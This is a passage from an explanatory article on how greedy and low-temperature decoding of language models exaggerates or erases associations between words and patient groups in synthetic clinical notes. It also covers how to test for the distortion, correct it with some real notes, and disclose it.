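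Hou and Wang write the error in a difference between two groups as the error in one group's average minus the error in the other's. In the "fall" example, the older patients' rate is 0.74 points too high and the younger patients' rate is 0.19 points too low, so the difference is 0.93 points too large, although the rate for all 2,000 patients is off by less than 0.3 points. Hou and Wang give a more extreme example in which 30 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other actually hold some view, but a model gives 50 percent for both. If the groups are equally large, the overall figure is exactly right, but the model shows no difference between the groups.

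Other errors can add to the ones from decoding. Race was missing for 45 percent of the birth patients, so Hulchafo and colleagues estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. Their classifier also made mistakes, with precision and recall of about 0.8 each in an earlier test. A classifier like this may have different error rates on generated notes, because their wording is more uniform than the wording it learned from.

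### Wrong rankings when analysts screen many words

Analysts often start without a particular word in mind, so they test every word in the vocabulary for a difference between two groups and follow up the strongest results. They commonly rank the words by z-score, the log odds ratio divided by its standard error. The table shows the expected z-scores for three words, assuming 1,000 notes per group and a choice between two wordings in each case.

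| Share of real notes, groups A and B | Plain sampling | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 9.6 | 13.0 | 7.6 | In every note |
| 30% and 15% | 7.9 | 8.7 | 3.4 | In no note |
| 55% and 45% | 4.5 | 8.8 | 16.6 | In all of A's notes, none of B's |

The word with the smallest real difference moves from last place to first as the temperature falls. The word that is really twice as common in group A drops down the list and then disappears, so a screen of greedily decoded text would never test it. Ranking by the odds ratio would keep the three words in the same order at any temperature above 0, but only because each has a single alternative. That ranking also tends to put very rare words, which have the least reliable estimates, at the top.

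Screening can also turn up words with no real difference between groups. Analysts who test thousands of words usually require stronger evidence for each, to allow for flukes. With 10,000 words, the common Bonferroni correction requires a z-score of about 4.6. In the earlier "dizziness" example, the model gave the word the same probability in both groups, but sampling at T = 0.5 produced an odds ratio of 6. With only 100 notes per group, the expected z-score is 5.7, so the word would usually pass. The correction protects only against chance differences, and this one comes from the temperature setting. It would appear again in a second batch of notes generated the same way, and an analyst might reasonably but wrongly count that as a replication.

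The ranking of effects is sometimes roughly right even when their sizes are wrong. Hou and Wang cite a 2026 study by Ashokkumar and others in which GPT-4's predictions of experimental effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. The calibration slope was 0.56, so differences between the real effects were a little over half as large as predicted. For a second set of experiments, the correlation was only 0.39. After checking that the ranking holds in their field, an analyst could perhaps use such output to choose which hypotheses to test on real people, but not to work out how many people the test would need.

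### Rare words and outbreak surveillance

Suppose an unusual symptom normally appears in 10 of every 10,000 emergency-department complaints, and an outbreak raises the number to 100. If a model has learned both rates, plain sampling reproduces the rise. At T = 0.5, the two-wording formula gives an expected 0.01 complaints with the symptom per 10,000 before the outbreak and 1 during it. The ratio has grown from 10 to about 100, but one complaint in 10,000 would go unnoticed. Under greedy decoding, the symptom would not appear in either period.

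The loss is smaller when the word competes with many other uncommon wordings. The word may become more frequent if the affected patients share a distinctive diagnosis code, since it could then be the most probable description for that code. But early in an outbreak of a new disease, no such code exists. Staff record the patients under various existing codes, so the new word has a low probability for each kind of record, and high-probability decoding removes it. A model trained before the outbreak would not produce the word at any temperature.

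A study of rephrased notes offers related evidence, although it concerns lost detail in general. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three small open models rewrite 4.6 million real hospital notes at a temperature of 0.75 and a top-p of 0.9. They then trained a program to assign diagnosis codes to the notes from a set of almost 8,000. Its F1 score was 0.56 with the real notes but 0.45 to 0.52 with the rephrased ones. In a separate check of five long notes, the versions by Llama, one of the three models, preserved only 31 percent of the facts.

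The models seem to have dropped details mostly because the notes were long, and decoding was probably not the main cause. When the models rewrote each note in chunks of about 150 words at the same temperature, the coding score recovered to between 0.52 and 0.55.

### Patients with identical records

Real notes differ even between patients with identical coded records. The variance in whether a word appears in a note is therefore the sum of the average variance among patients with identical records and the variance between groups with different records. Greedy decoding reduces the first part to zero because it generates the same note whenever the record is the same.

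Among the older patients in the "fall" example, that first part makes up about a third of the total. In greedy text, the record would seem to determine completely whether staff write the word, so a researcher studying how consistently clinicians describe similar patients would conclude that they are perfectly consistent. Greedy decoding also removes any tendency of two words to occur together among patients with the same record.

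Low temperature reduces the variation more gradually. In the survey experiments in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 cut the average variance of a prompted model's answers from 0.078 to 0.068, though it was already too low at 1.0. The distance between the model's answers and real people's grew from 0.213 to 0.235, where 0 is a perfect match.

Lost variation also affects the margin of error. If a model writes r notes for each of K records, Hou and Wang show that the variance of the average is

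(A + B/r) / K

where A is the variance between records and B the average variance within them. Writing more notes per record reduces only the second term. Under greedy decoding B is already zero, so the extra notes are copies and add no information. An analyst who has 20 notes for each record and treats them all as independent will get a standard error that is too small by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

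### Rediscovering the rule that generated the text

When greedy decoding produces a complaint from a coded record, as in Lee's study, the complaint depends only on that record. An analyst who looks for links between the words and the codes will find the model's rule for turning codes into words and may mistake it for a fact about patients.

Hospitals sometimes check diagnosis codes by comparing them with the notes. Suppose real notes mention a fall for 80 percent of the patients who have a code for one. If mentioning the fall is the standard wording for those records, greedy decoding mentions it for all of them, and an auditor would conclude that the codes and notes agree perfectly. Plain sampling would bring the figure back to 80 percent, but the check would still be worthless because the notes are generated from the codes. If a clerk had entered the code for a fall by mistake, the model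 would probably have written "fall" in the note as well.

The same reasoning applies to anything missing from the record. If a model sees only a patient's age, sex and diagnosis, its choice of words cannot carry any other information about that patient. The word "weakness" may well predict who later died, but only because it reflects age, sex or diagnosis. Hou and Wang describe a similar problem in simulated surveys. If a model answers a survey question correctly after reading an interview that contains the answer, it has retrieved the answer rather than predicted it.

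Generated text can be useful for testing statistical methods when the rule linking words to patient characteristics is known in advance. In *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021) built text generators in which a hidden characteristic, such as a patient's socioeconomic status, changes the probabilities of words by a chosen amount. They then tested whether four methods could recover a causal effect they had set. Real notes do not allow this test because nobody knows the true effect.

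### Why good predictions do not show valid inference

People who publish synthetic notes often defend their quality by showing that a program can make good predictions from them. Liu and colleagues' results look encouraging here. Besides assigning diagnosis codes, the team predicted deaths in hospital, readmissions within 30 days, and the payment category of each stay. On these last three tasks, programs trained on rephrased notes did about as well as those trained on real ones.

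A prediction score can stay high, or rise, when the associations are wrong. Suppose a word appears in 60 percent of the notes for one diagnosis and 40 percent for another. If the diagnoses are equally common, guessing from this word alone is right 60 percent of the time, and the odds ratio is 2.25. At T = 0.5, the shares become 69 and 31 percent, so the guess is right 69 percent of the time, but the odds ratio rises to 5.06. Lee's classifier, which did better on complaints generated by greedy decoding than on real ones, may have benefited from this effect.

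Liu and colleagues measured two of the tasks partly by AUROC, which is the chance that a program predicts a higher risk for a patient who had the outcome, such as death, than for one who did not. This score depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so doubling every log-odds would leave it unchanged. They also trained and tested each program on the same kind of text so that a change in writing style would not affect the scores. This was sensible for their purpose, but a program that learns an exaggerated association can still score well when the test text contains the same exaggeration.

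Liu and colleagues also checked fairness by age, sex and ethnicity, and found no significant change when they replaced real notes with rephrased ones. They used two measures, which compare the programs' predictions and error rates between patient groups. A program could score well on both even if some word were twice as strongly linked to one group in the rephrased notes, especially when the program relied on other words.

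Testing on real notes is a stricter but still limited check. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026) generated 3,137 notes about 87 invented clients of a housing agency. They trained a program on these notes to identify a client's most urgent need. When tested on real notes, it scored 83 percent as high as a program trained on real notes. Yet among real clients with more than one note, only 4.3 percent had a history close to that of any invented client. When the invented clients were replaced with a random sample of equally many real clients, the figure was 18.6 percent. A predictor can do well by learning the common cases, but an estimate for the whole population also needs the less common cases in the right proportions.

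Wood-Doughty and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested causal methods, some of which use a classifier to infer the hidden characteristic from the text. A more accurate classifier did not always lead to a better estimate of the causal effect.

### Why matching each frequency is not enough

Another common check compares the frequency of each word or variable in the synthetic data with its frequency in the real data. This check can miss even the largest possible distortion. In the earlier example, greedy decoding turns shares of 55 and 45 percent into 100 and 0. If the two groups are the same size, the word's overall frequency is 50 percent in both the real and the synthetic data.

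Relations between variables can also disappear while the frequencies stay accurate. In a simulation with five medical variables, Decruyenaere and colleagues tuned CTGAN according to how well each variable matched the real data on its own. With 5,000 patients, the mean age in the generated data was off by less than 1 percent, but the estimated effect of age on death was 98 percent too small. They suggest that the tuning may have caused this, because it did not reward preserving relations between variables.

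In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, the model that came closer to real people's answers on individual questions was worse at reproducing the correlations between questions, so choosing a model by individual answers would have selected the worse one for studying those correlations. This model was trained on Reddit posts from particular demographic groups, while the other was only instructed to answer as a member of the group. The trained model's pattern of correlations had a correlation of only 0.09 with the real pattern, compared with 0.16 for the instructed model. The patterns in two random halves of the real survey had a correlation of 0.999, so both models were very far from the achievable level.

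### Uses that are little affected

Exaggerated associations matter little when nobody draws conclusions from the word counts. A developer testing whether a program can import, display and search clinical notes needs text of the right format and length, and an analyst can write and debug code on synthetic notes before running it on real ones. Lin and colleagues recommend their notes for research, education, prototypes and benchmarks, but explicitly not for estimates about real populations.

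Software often fails on misspellings, odd abbreviations and other rare input, which low temperature tends to remove. Testers can use notes generated at low temperature to show that a program works on ordinary text, but they need more varied notes to test its robustness.

Synthetic notes can also help train predictive models, provided that developers test the models on real notes. When Liu and colleagues added rephrased notes to the real training notes, the F1 score for 391 rare diagnosis codes rose from 0.04 to 0.10 on real test notes. The score is still low, but a developer with real test notes can measure the improvement. An analyst who has only synthetic notes cannot check an odds ratio this way.

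## How to detect and correct the distortion

A fair test compares three sets of notes on the same patients: the real notes, notes the model generates with plain sampling, and notes it generates with the planned decoding rule. None of the clinical studies described above made this comparison for words and patient groups, although it requires no new methods.

### Running the test

Before reading the output, the team lists the words and patient groups it will compare. Otherwise it will tend to pick the most striking gaps, some of which are flukes. The list should include standard words for a condition, such as "fall", and words that staff use occasionally for all sorts of patients, such as "malaise". It should also include some words with no link to the groups in real notes, because greedy decoding can create links as well as exaggerate or erase them.

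Next, the team takes real records that the model did not train on and generates text for each one under both decoding rules, using the same prompt. For the plain samples, the team sets the temperature to 1 and turns off top-k, top-p and repetition penalties. If users cannot control a commercial model's sampling, the team can measure only the total distortion relative to real notes.

For each word, the team then reports the share of notes that contain it in each group and each set of text, along with the risk difference, risk ratio and odds ratio. The shares matter most because they show when a word has vanished from both groups, and because readers can calculate the other measures from them.

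Counting single words can mislead, so the team should also count groups of synonyms. In one of Lee's examples, a woman had been in a traffic accident, and beam search gave five versions of her complaint, including "mvc", "mva" and "pt was in a car". A search for "mvc" would find only two of the five. It would also miss the real complaint, in which someone had typed "mv c". If the search misses such typing errors, the generated text may seem to mention accidents more often because its spelling is more consistent. If a word becomes rarer but its synonym group does not, the model has probably just changed its wording, but if the whole group becomes rarer, the notes have lost information. Negated phrases such as "denies fall" need a separate count.

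To get confidence intervals, the team draws patients at random with replacement, keeps each patient's real and generated notes together, and recalculates the odds ratios. The interval is the middle 95 percent of the results from about 1,000 repeats. This method accounts for the real and generated notes describing the same patients, which is impossible with Lee's published totals. The risk difference can still be calculated if a word's count is zero in some of the repeats.

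### How many records a rare word needs

Suppose a word appears in 2 percent of group A's plain samples and 1 percent of group B's. The team wants to be able to detect a doubling of the odds ratio, which would happen if greedy decoding cut group B's share to 0.5 percent. The odds ratios would be 2.02 and 4.06, a difference of 0.70 on the logarithmic scale. With n records per group, and treating the two sets of text as independent, the variance of that difference is

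(1/0.02 + 1/0.98 + 1/0.01 + 1/0.99 + 1/0.02 + 1/0.98 + 1/0.005 + 1/0.995) / n = 404/n

A test at the usual 5 percent significance level has an 80 percent chance of detecting the change if the difference is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). The standard error can therefore be at most 0.25, which requires about 6,500 records per group. Even then, the word would appear in only about 65 of group B's plain samples and 33 of its greedy texts.

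Testing 100 words with a Bonferroni correction raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.48 and the required sample to about 15,500 records per group. The true requirement is probably somewhat lower, because the two texts for each patient tend to agree. Generating more plain samples for each record would also help a little, but generating more greedy texts would not, because greedy decoding produces the same text each time.

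### Locating the cause

The pattern of odds ratios shows where the distortion comes from. The numbers in this table are invented. The last two columns give the model's and the decoder's shares of the distortion, using the logarithmic split.

| Source of the distortion | Real notes | Plain sampling | Intended rule | Model's share | Decoder's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rule only | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.69 |
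| Model only | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Both | 2.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

In the last row, someone who compared only the final text with the real notes would find nothing wrong, but the exaggeration would appear as soon as anyone changed the temperature.

A list of odds ratios is hard to read when there are many groups, such as ten age bands. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) propose two summary measures for survey answers that would also work for words. Both use the distance between every pair of groups. For a word that a note either contains or lacks, this is the absolute difference between the two groups' shares of notes containing the word. The first measure is the median distance in the generated text divided by the median distance in the real text. It is above 1 if the differences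 between groups are exaggerated and below 1 if they are compressed. The second is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, which shows whether the same pairs of groups differ most in both texts.

The second measure, the correlation, mattered more in the tests. Its median was only about 0.06 across 164 combinations of model, question and method of reading the answers, so the models mostly put the differences between the wrong groups. If there are only two groups and the model swaps their shares, the odds ratio would show the reversal, but neither of these measures can detect it because the single distance between the groups stays the same.

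### What the remedies fix and what they cost

| Remedy | What it can fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | All of the decoder's share | More errors, and rare personal details may return |
| Moderate temperature | Part of the decoder's share | Some distortion and some errors remain |
| Drawing facts before writing | Links between groups and the chosen facts | Someone must know the real distribution |
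| Calibration | Words or answers with known real frequencies | Words that never appear stay missing |
| Fine-tuning | Part of the model's share | Needs real notes and can harm other abilities |

Plain sampling is the obvious choice if the model's share is small, but it brings back the model's unlikely mistakes and had the worst diagnosis scores in Lee's tests. It could also compromise privacy. Greedy decoding kept all 84 known names out of Lee's synthetic complaints. If the network had learned how often the names occur, plain sampling would have put them in roughly 14 to 19 of every 100,000 complaints, and some of those could have pointed to a real doctor or visit.

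A team that switches to plain sampling should repeat its privacy checks. Lin and colleagues checked for copied text and found that 13 of the 210,039 distinct ten-word sequences in their synthetic case notes also occurred in the real notes. Removing faulty notes afterwards is also risky, because a filter that rejects unusual wordings favours common ones, as a low temperature does.

A temperature slightly below 1 may be a reasonable compromise. For a choice between two wordings, T = 0.9 raises an odds ratio of 1.5 to only 1.57, but it raises one of 8.4 to 10.6. In the earlier example of stray tokens in 100-token notes, it would raise the share of clean notes from 37 percent to about 55 percent, if each step is a choice between one suitable and one unsuitable token. Whether the compromise is worthwhile depends on how strong the important associations are.

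#### Choosing the facts before the wording

Che and colleagues chose a character's gender before writing the story. Lin and colleagues applied a more general version of this remedy to notes from a housing agency. They used a model on their own computers to extract facts such as needs, services and barriers from the real notes, and estimated how often these facts occur, occur together and change over time. A program then drew sets of facts for invented clients at those rates, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turned each set into a note.

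For comparison, Lin and colleagues gave the same writing model only a one-line scenario. The notes based on sampled facts were about four times closer to the real notes in how often different kinds of sentence occurred, such as referrals or client responses. Along with the sampled facts, the model had also received earlier notes and examples of real style, so the improvement is not due to the sampled facts alone.

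The writing model also has to follow the facts. Using a language model as a judge, Lin and colleagues found that the notes expressed 81 percent of the facts and contradicted 4 percent. If a writing model leaves out a fact equally often in both groups, the odds ratio barely changes. Suppose a program assigns a fall to 9.3 percent of older patients and 1.2 percent of younger ones, and the model mentions it 81 percent of the time. The odds ratio drops only from 8.4 to 8.3, although both groups' notes mention too few falls. The association changes much more if the model leaves out falls mainly for younger patients, perhaps because falls seem less plausible for them. Naming the patient's group in the prompt does not prevent this.

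This remedy controls only the facts that someone thought to include. Greedy decoding would still describe every fall in the same words, and could still exaggerate the links between all the other words and patient groups.

#### Calibration and fine-tuning

If the real frequency of a word in each group is known, an analyst can weight the generated notes to match it. In Lee's data, "fall" appeared in 48 real and 27 synthetic complaints from the younger patients. Each of those 27 would count as 1.78 complaints (48/27), and each of the older patients' 229 would count as 0.90 (207/229). If the complaints without the word are weighted the same way, the odds ratio returns to 8.4. This corrects one word but may distort others. It can't restore a word like "malaise" under greedy decoding, because multiplying a count of zero by any weight can't produce the real count of 20.

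Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, had 15 models estimate how demographic groups would answer survey questions, then fitted regressions that turned the models' percentages into more realistic ones. The regressions also work on new questions. Agreement with real answers rose by an average of 16.3 points on a 100-point scale, and one to ten real answer distributions were enough to help. But agreement fell for some groups. Each regression applied the same adjustment to every group, so it could reduce general overconfidence but not fix an error specific to one group.

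Fine-tuning, which means further training on real examples, changes the model's probabilities themselves. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on opinion polls. On questions the model had not seen, this reduced the average distance between its answers and people's from 0.22 to 0.13. Open-ended quiz questions, which are more like clinical notes, were harder. Training only reduced the share of questions where none of the model's answers matched a human answer from about 30 percent to 20 percent. The model trained on the quiz also lost some of its creative ability.

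Fine-tuning on overall averages may not improve how a model represents differences between groups. da Silva and colleagues trained models on national survey results for Germany and Mexico. Training on the Mexican results moved the models' answers for Mexico 0.038 closer to the national average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered their combined score for representing groups within the country by 0.010. This is unsurprising, because the training answers contained no information about those groups. For clinical text, the training examples would need to pair each group's records with that group's own notes. Even then, a mode-seeking decoding rule would distort the improved probabilities, as it did for the image labels that Jia and colleagues corrected.

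### Why higher temperatures and equal shares do not fix the model

Raising the temperature above 1 weakens the associations a model has learned too strongly, but it also weakens the correct ones. Suppose a model has learned an odds ratio of 4 for a word whose real odds ratio is 2, and has correctly learned an odds ratio of 2 for another word. For choices between two wordings, a temperature of 2 replaces each odds ratio with its square root. The exaggerated odds ratio falls to 2, the correct value, but the accurate one falls to 1.41.

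Adjusting the temperature is even less useful when the model has learned a link backwards. If a word appears in 40 percent of group A's real notes and 60 percent of group B's, and the model has swapped the two figures, the model's odds ratio for group A relative to group B is 2.25 instead of 0.44. For a single choice between two wordings, raising the temperature moves this ratio toward 1 but never below it.

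When a model ranks the answers in the wrong order, no temperature can make its distribution match the real one. Jo's results show this limit. A single temperature for all questions reduced the average distance between the distributions from 0.22 to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question, using the real answers, still left a distance of 0.11.

A target of equal numbers of men and women is wrong when the real numbers differ. The French data that Ducel and colleagues used had about 7 men with breast cancer for every 1,000 women, so a set of 1,000 breast cancer notes should include about 7 men. A 50–50 target would produce 500. Using the same target for every condition would remove all links between sex and disease, including the real ones.

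Equal numbers can still be useful for other purposes. A teacher may want students to see several men with breast cancer, and a developer may want enough of them to train a classifier. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) describes fairness-motivated data as a deliberate departure from the real distribution, in which the designer looks for the closest distribution that meets a chosen fairness criterion. An analyst who doesn't know that the equal split was deliberate may mistake it for the real ratio of men to women among patients, but one who does know can restore the real ratio by giving each man's note a weight of 0.014 and each woman's a weight of 1.986.

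### Correcting an estimate with some real notes

A research team may be able to get real notes for only some patients, because each note needs redaction and approval. The team can measure the error in the generated text for those patients and subtract that error from the result for everyone else.

Suppose the log odds ratio between "fall" and old age is 2.80 in generated notes for a large set of patients. For a separate random subset, the team also has the real notes. In that subset, the log odds ratio is 2.90 in the generated notes and 2.10 in the real ones, so the generated text overstates it by 0.80. The corrected estimate is

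2.80 − (2.90 − 2.10) = 2.00

As an odds ratio, this is 7.4 instead of 16.4.

Reordering the sum as 2.10 + (2.80 − 2.90) shows why the method works. The estimate from the real notes is 2.10. The other two numbers both measure the association in generated text, 2.80 in the large set and 2.90 in the subset, so they differ only by chance. Subtracting one from the other cancels the exaggeration, however large it is, and leaves a small adjustment for the subset's slightly stronger association.

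Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, call this estimator "predict-then-debias". It belongs to a family of methods that took its name from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For a simple share, let f be 1 if a patient's generated note contains the word and 0 if not, and let Y be the same for the real note. With N patients in the large set and n in the subset, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues gives

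corrected share = average of f in the large set − average of (f − Y) in the subset

with a 95% interval of

± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

The odds ratio is calculated from each group's corrected share. For a logistic regression, a similar correction is made in the equations that determine the coefficients.

One test of the correction estimated the odds ratio between two properties of proteins, using predictions from the AI system AlphaFold in place of measurements of one property. The uncorrected predictions greatly overestimated the odds ratio. With the correction, the researchers needed 316 real measurements to show that the association was positive, compared with 799 when they used real measurements alone.

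#### The variance cost

The correction adds uncertainty of its own. With independent patients, Kluger and colleagues give the variance of the corrected log odds ratio as the variance of the large-set estimate plus the variance of the gap in the subset. Suppose the standard error is 0.05 for the large set and 0.30 for each of the two subset estimates. If the word is about as common as "fall" in Lee's real complaints, this means roughly 1,100 patients per group in the subset. The result then depends on how closely the real and generated estimates move together:

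| Correlation between real and generated estimates | Real notes only | Corrected | Corrected, with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the corrected estimate is 2.00 with an interval of about 1.62 to 2.38, compared with 1.51 to 2.69 from the real notes alone. At 0.3, the corrected estimate is less precise than the estimate from the real notes alone.

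*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem with a weight λ, which in this example gives 2.10 + λ × (2.80 − 2.90). A weight of 1 applies the full correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the real notes. The method chooses λ from the data to minimize the variance, so the result is essentially never worse than using the real notes alone, except when the subset is small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for normally distributed data that the weighted method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.2 for 27 real notes.

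*A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (Zrnic, 2024) calculates the intervals by resampling, which avoids deriving a new variance formula for each statistic. The procedure resamples the subset and the large set separately, repeats the subtraction each time, and takes the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

Greedy decoding can produce better text for this correction than plain sampling, because the correction removes bias but not random variation. Among the older patients in the earlier mixture example, mentions of a fall in the real notes have a correlation of 0.81 with mentions in the greedy notes, but only 0.66 with mentions in plain samples. Greedy decoding may therefore be better for a dataset that people will correct, although plain sampling is better for one that they will analyse as it stands. If greedy decoding has erased a word, so that f is 0 for everyone, the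 generated notes add no information and the corrected estimate is the same as the one from the real notes.

#### Choosing which real notes to obtain

A random subset is wasteful for a rare word, because most of the notes will not contain it. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allow the chance of selection to vary, provided that the researchers know it for every document and it is never zero. Their method, design-based supervised learning, replaces each outcome with

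g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

where g is a prediction of Y, R is 1 if the team obtained the real note and 0 if not, and π is the probability of obtaining it. The researchers then run their regression on these values.

For example, a team could obtain the real note for every patient whose generated note mentions a fall, and for 5 percent of the rest. If a real note in that 5 percent mentions a fall where g was 0, its value is 0 + (1 − 0)/0.05 = 20, because the note stands for itself and about 19 similar notes that the team didn't obtain. Averages of these values are right, even though a single value of 20 looks absurd. However, a few such values can make the estimate unstable, so π should not be too small.

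Egami and colleagues designed the method for labels that language models assign to existing documents, such as whether a post contains misinformation. In one such dataset, the model's labels were 78 percent accurate, but 95 percent intervals based on them contained the true share of misinformation less than 1 percent of the time. Applying the correction with 100 expert labels raised this to 96 percent. The method applies when the word is the outcome of the regression. If the word is an explanatory variable, Kluger and colleagues' version works, and it can also handle subsets with several notes per patient.

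### What the correction assumes

The subset must represent the patients under study, either as a simple random sample or through known selection probabilities. If a hospital releases only the notes that were easy to redact, the error in those notes may differ from the error in the rest. Song and colleagues found that when the missing data depend on the missing values themselves, every method they tried was biased, including using real data alone.

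The model must not have trained on the notes in the subset. If it did, its text for those patients will probably resemble the real notes too closely. The measured gap might then be 0.30 instead of 0.80, and the correction would remove too little. When a team has too few notes to set some aside, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a way to use the same notes for both training and measuring the error. The team divides the notes into, say, ten parts and trains ten models, each without one part. It then measures the error on each part with the model trained without that part.

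Both sets of generated notes must also come from the same model, prompt and decoding rule. A gap measured at T = 0.5 is not reliable evidence about text generated at T = 1.

These methods need a real note to pair with each generated note in the subset, so they do not suit notes about fictional patients. Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, create the missing pairs by giving the model one real text at a time and prompting it for a similar one. Their estimator uses the synthetic texts only to the extent that they help predict the errors in the real data, so uninformative texts do not make the estimates worse in large samples. However, hospitals would have to give the model real notes, which could leak into its output.

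For an analyst with no real notes, *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* proposes learning how large the errors tend to be from related tasks that have real data. For example, a hospital might publish the gap between real and generated notes for 50 words, and the analyst could use those gaps to judge a 51st. This works only if the new word is like the others in the relevant ways. The gaps for standard diagnostic words would be a poor guide to an occasional word, because greedy decoding tends to exaggerate standard words and erase occasional ones.

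### What a synthetic corpus should disclose

Some publications already report part of what an analyst needs. *Can GPT-3.5 generate and code discharge summaries?* gives the exact model version and the temperature, which was 0, or 0.1 for a second summary of the same set of codes. At such low temperatures, the second summaries probably add little variety. Lin and colleagues published standard documentation with their notes, including a list of unsuitable uses.

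Anyone who releases synthetic clinical text should state:

- the model, its exact version, and any fine-tuning, including whether the training data contained the records behind the released notes
- the decoding rule, with the temperature, top-k, top-p, beam width and any repetition penalties, and whether the software actually applied them
- the full prompt, the patient characteristics it contained, and any facts drawn in advance, with the distribution they came from
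- how many notes come from each record, with a code that links them, so that analysts do not treat copies as independent
- how many notes a filter or a person rejected or rewrote, by patient group
- any deliberate departure from real frequencies, such as a 50–50 target or random noise added to protect privacy
- word frequencies by patient group in the real notes, in plain samples and in the released text, for a list of words chosen in advance
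- the results of checks for copied text and personal details.

If publishing the real frequencies would breach privacy rules, the hospital could release only the gap in the log odds ratio for each word, with its standard error. For a commercial model whose provider controls the sampling, the correct entry for the decoding rule is "unknown", even if the request specified a temperature of 0.
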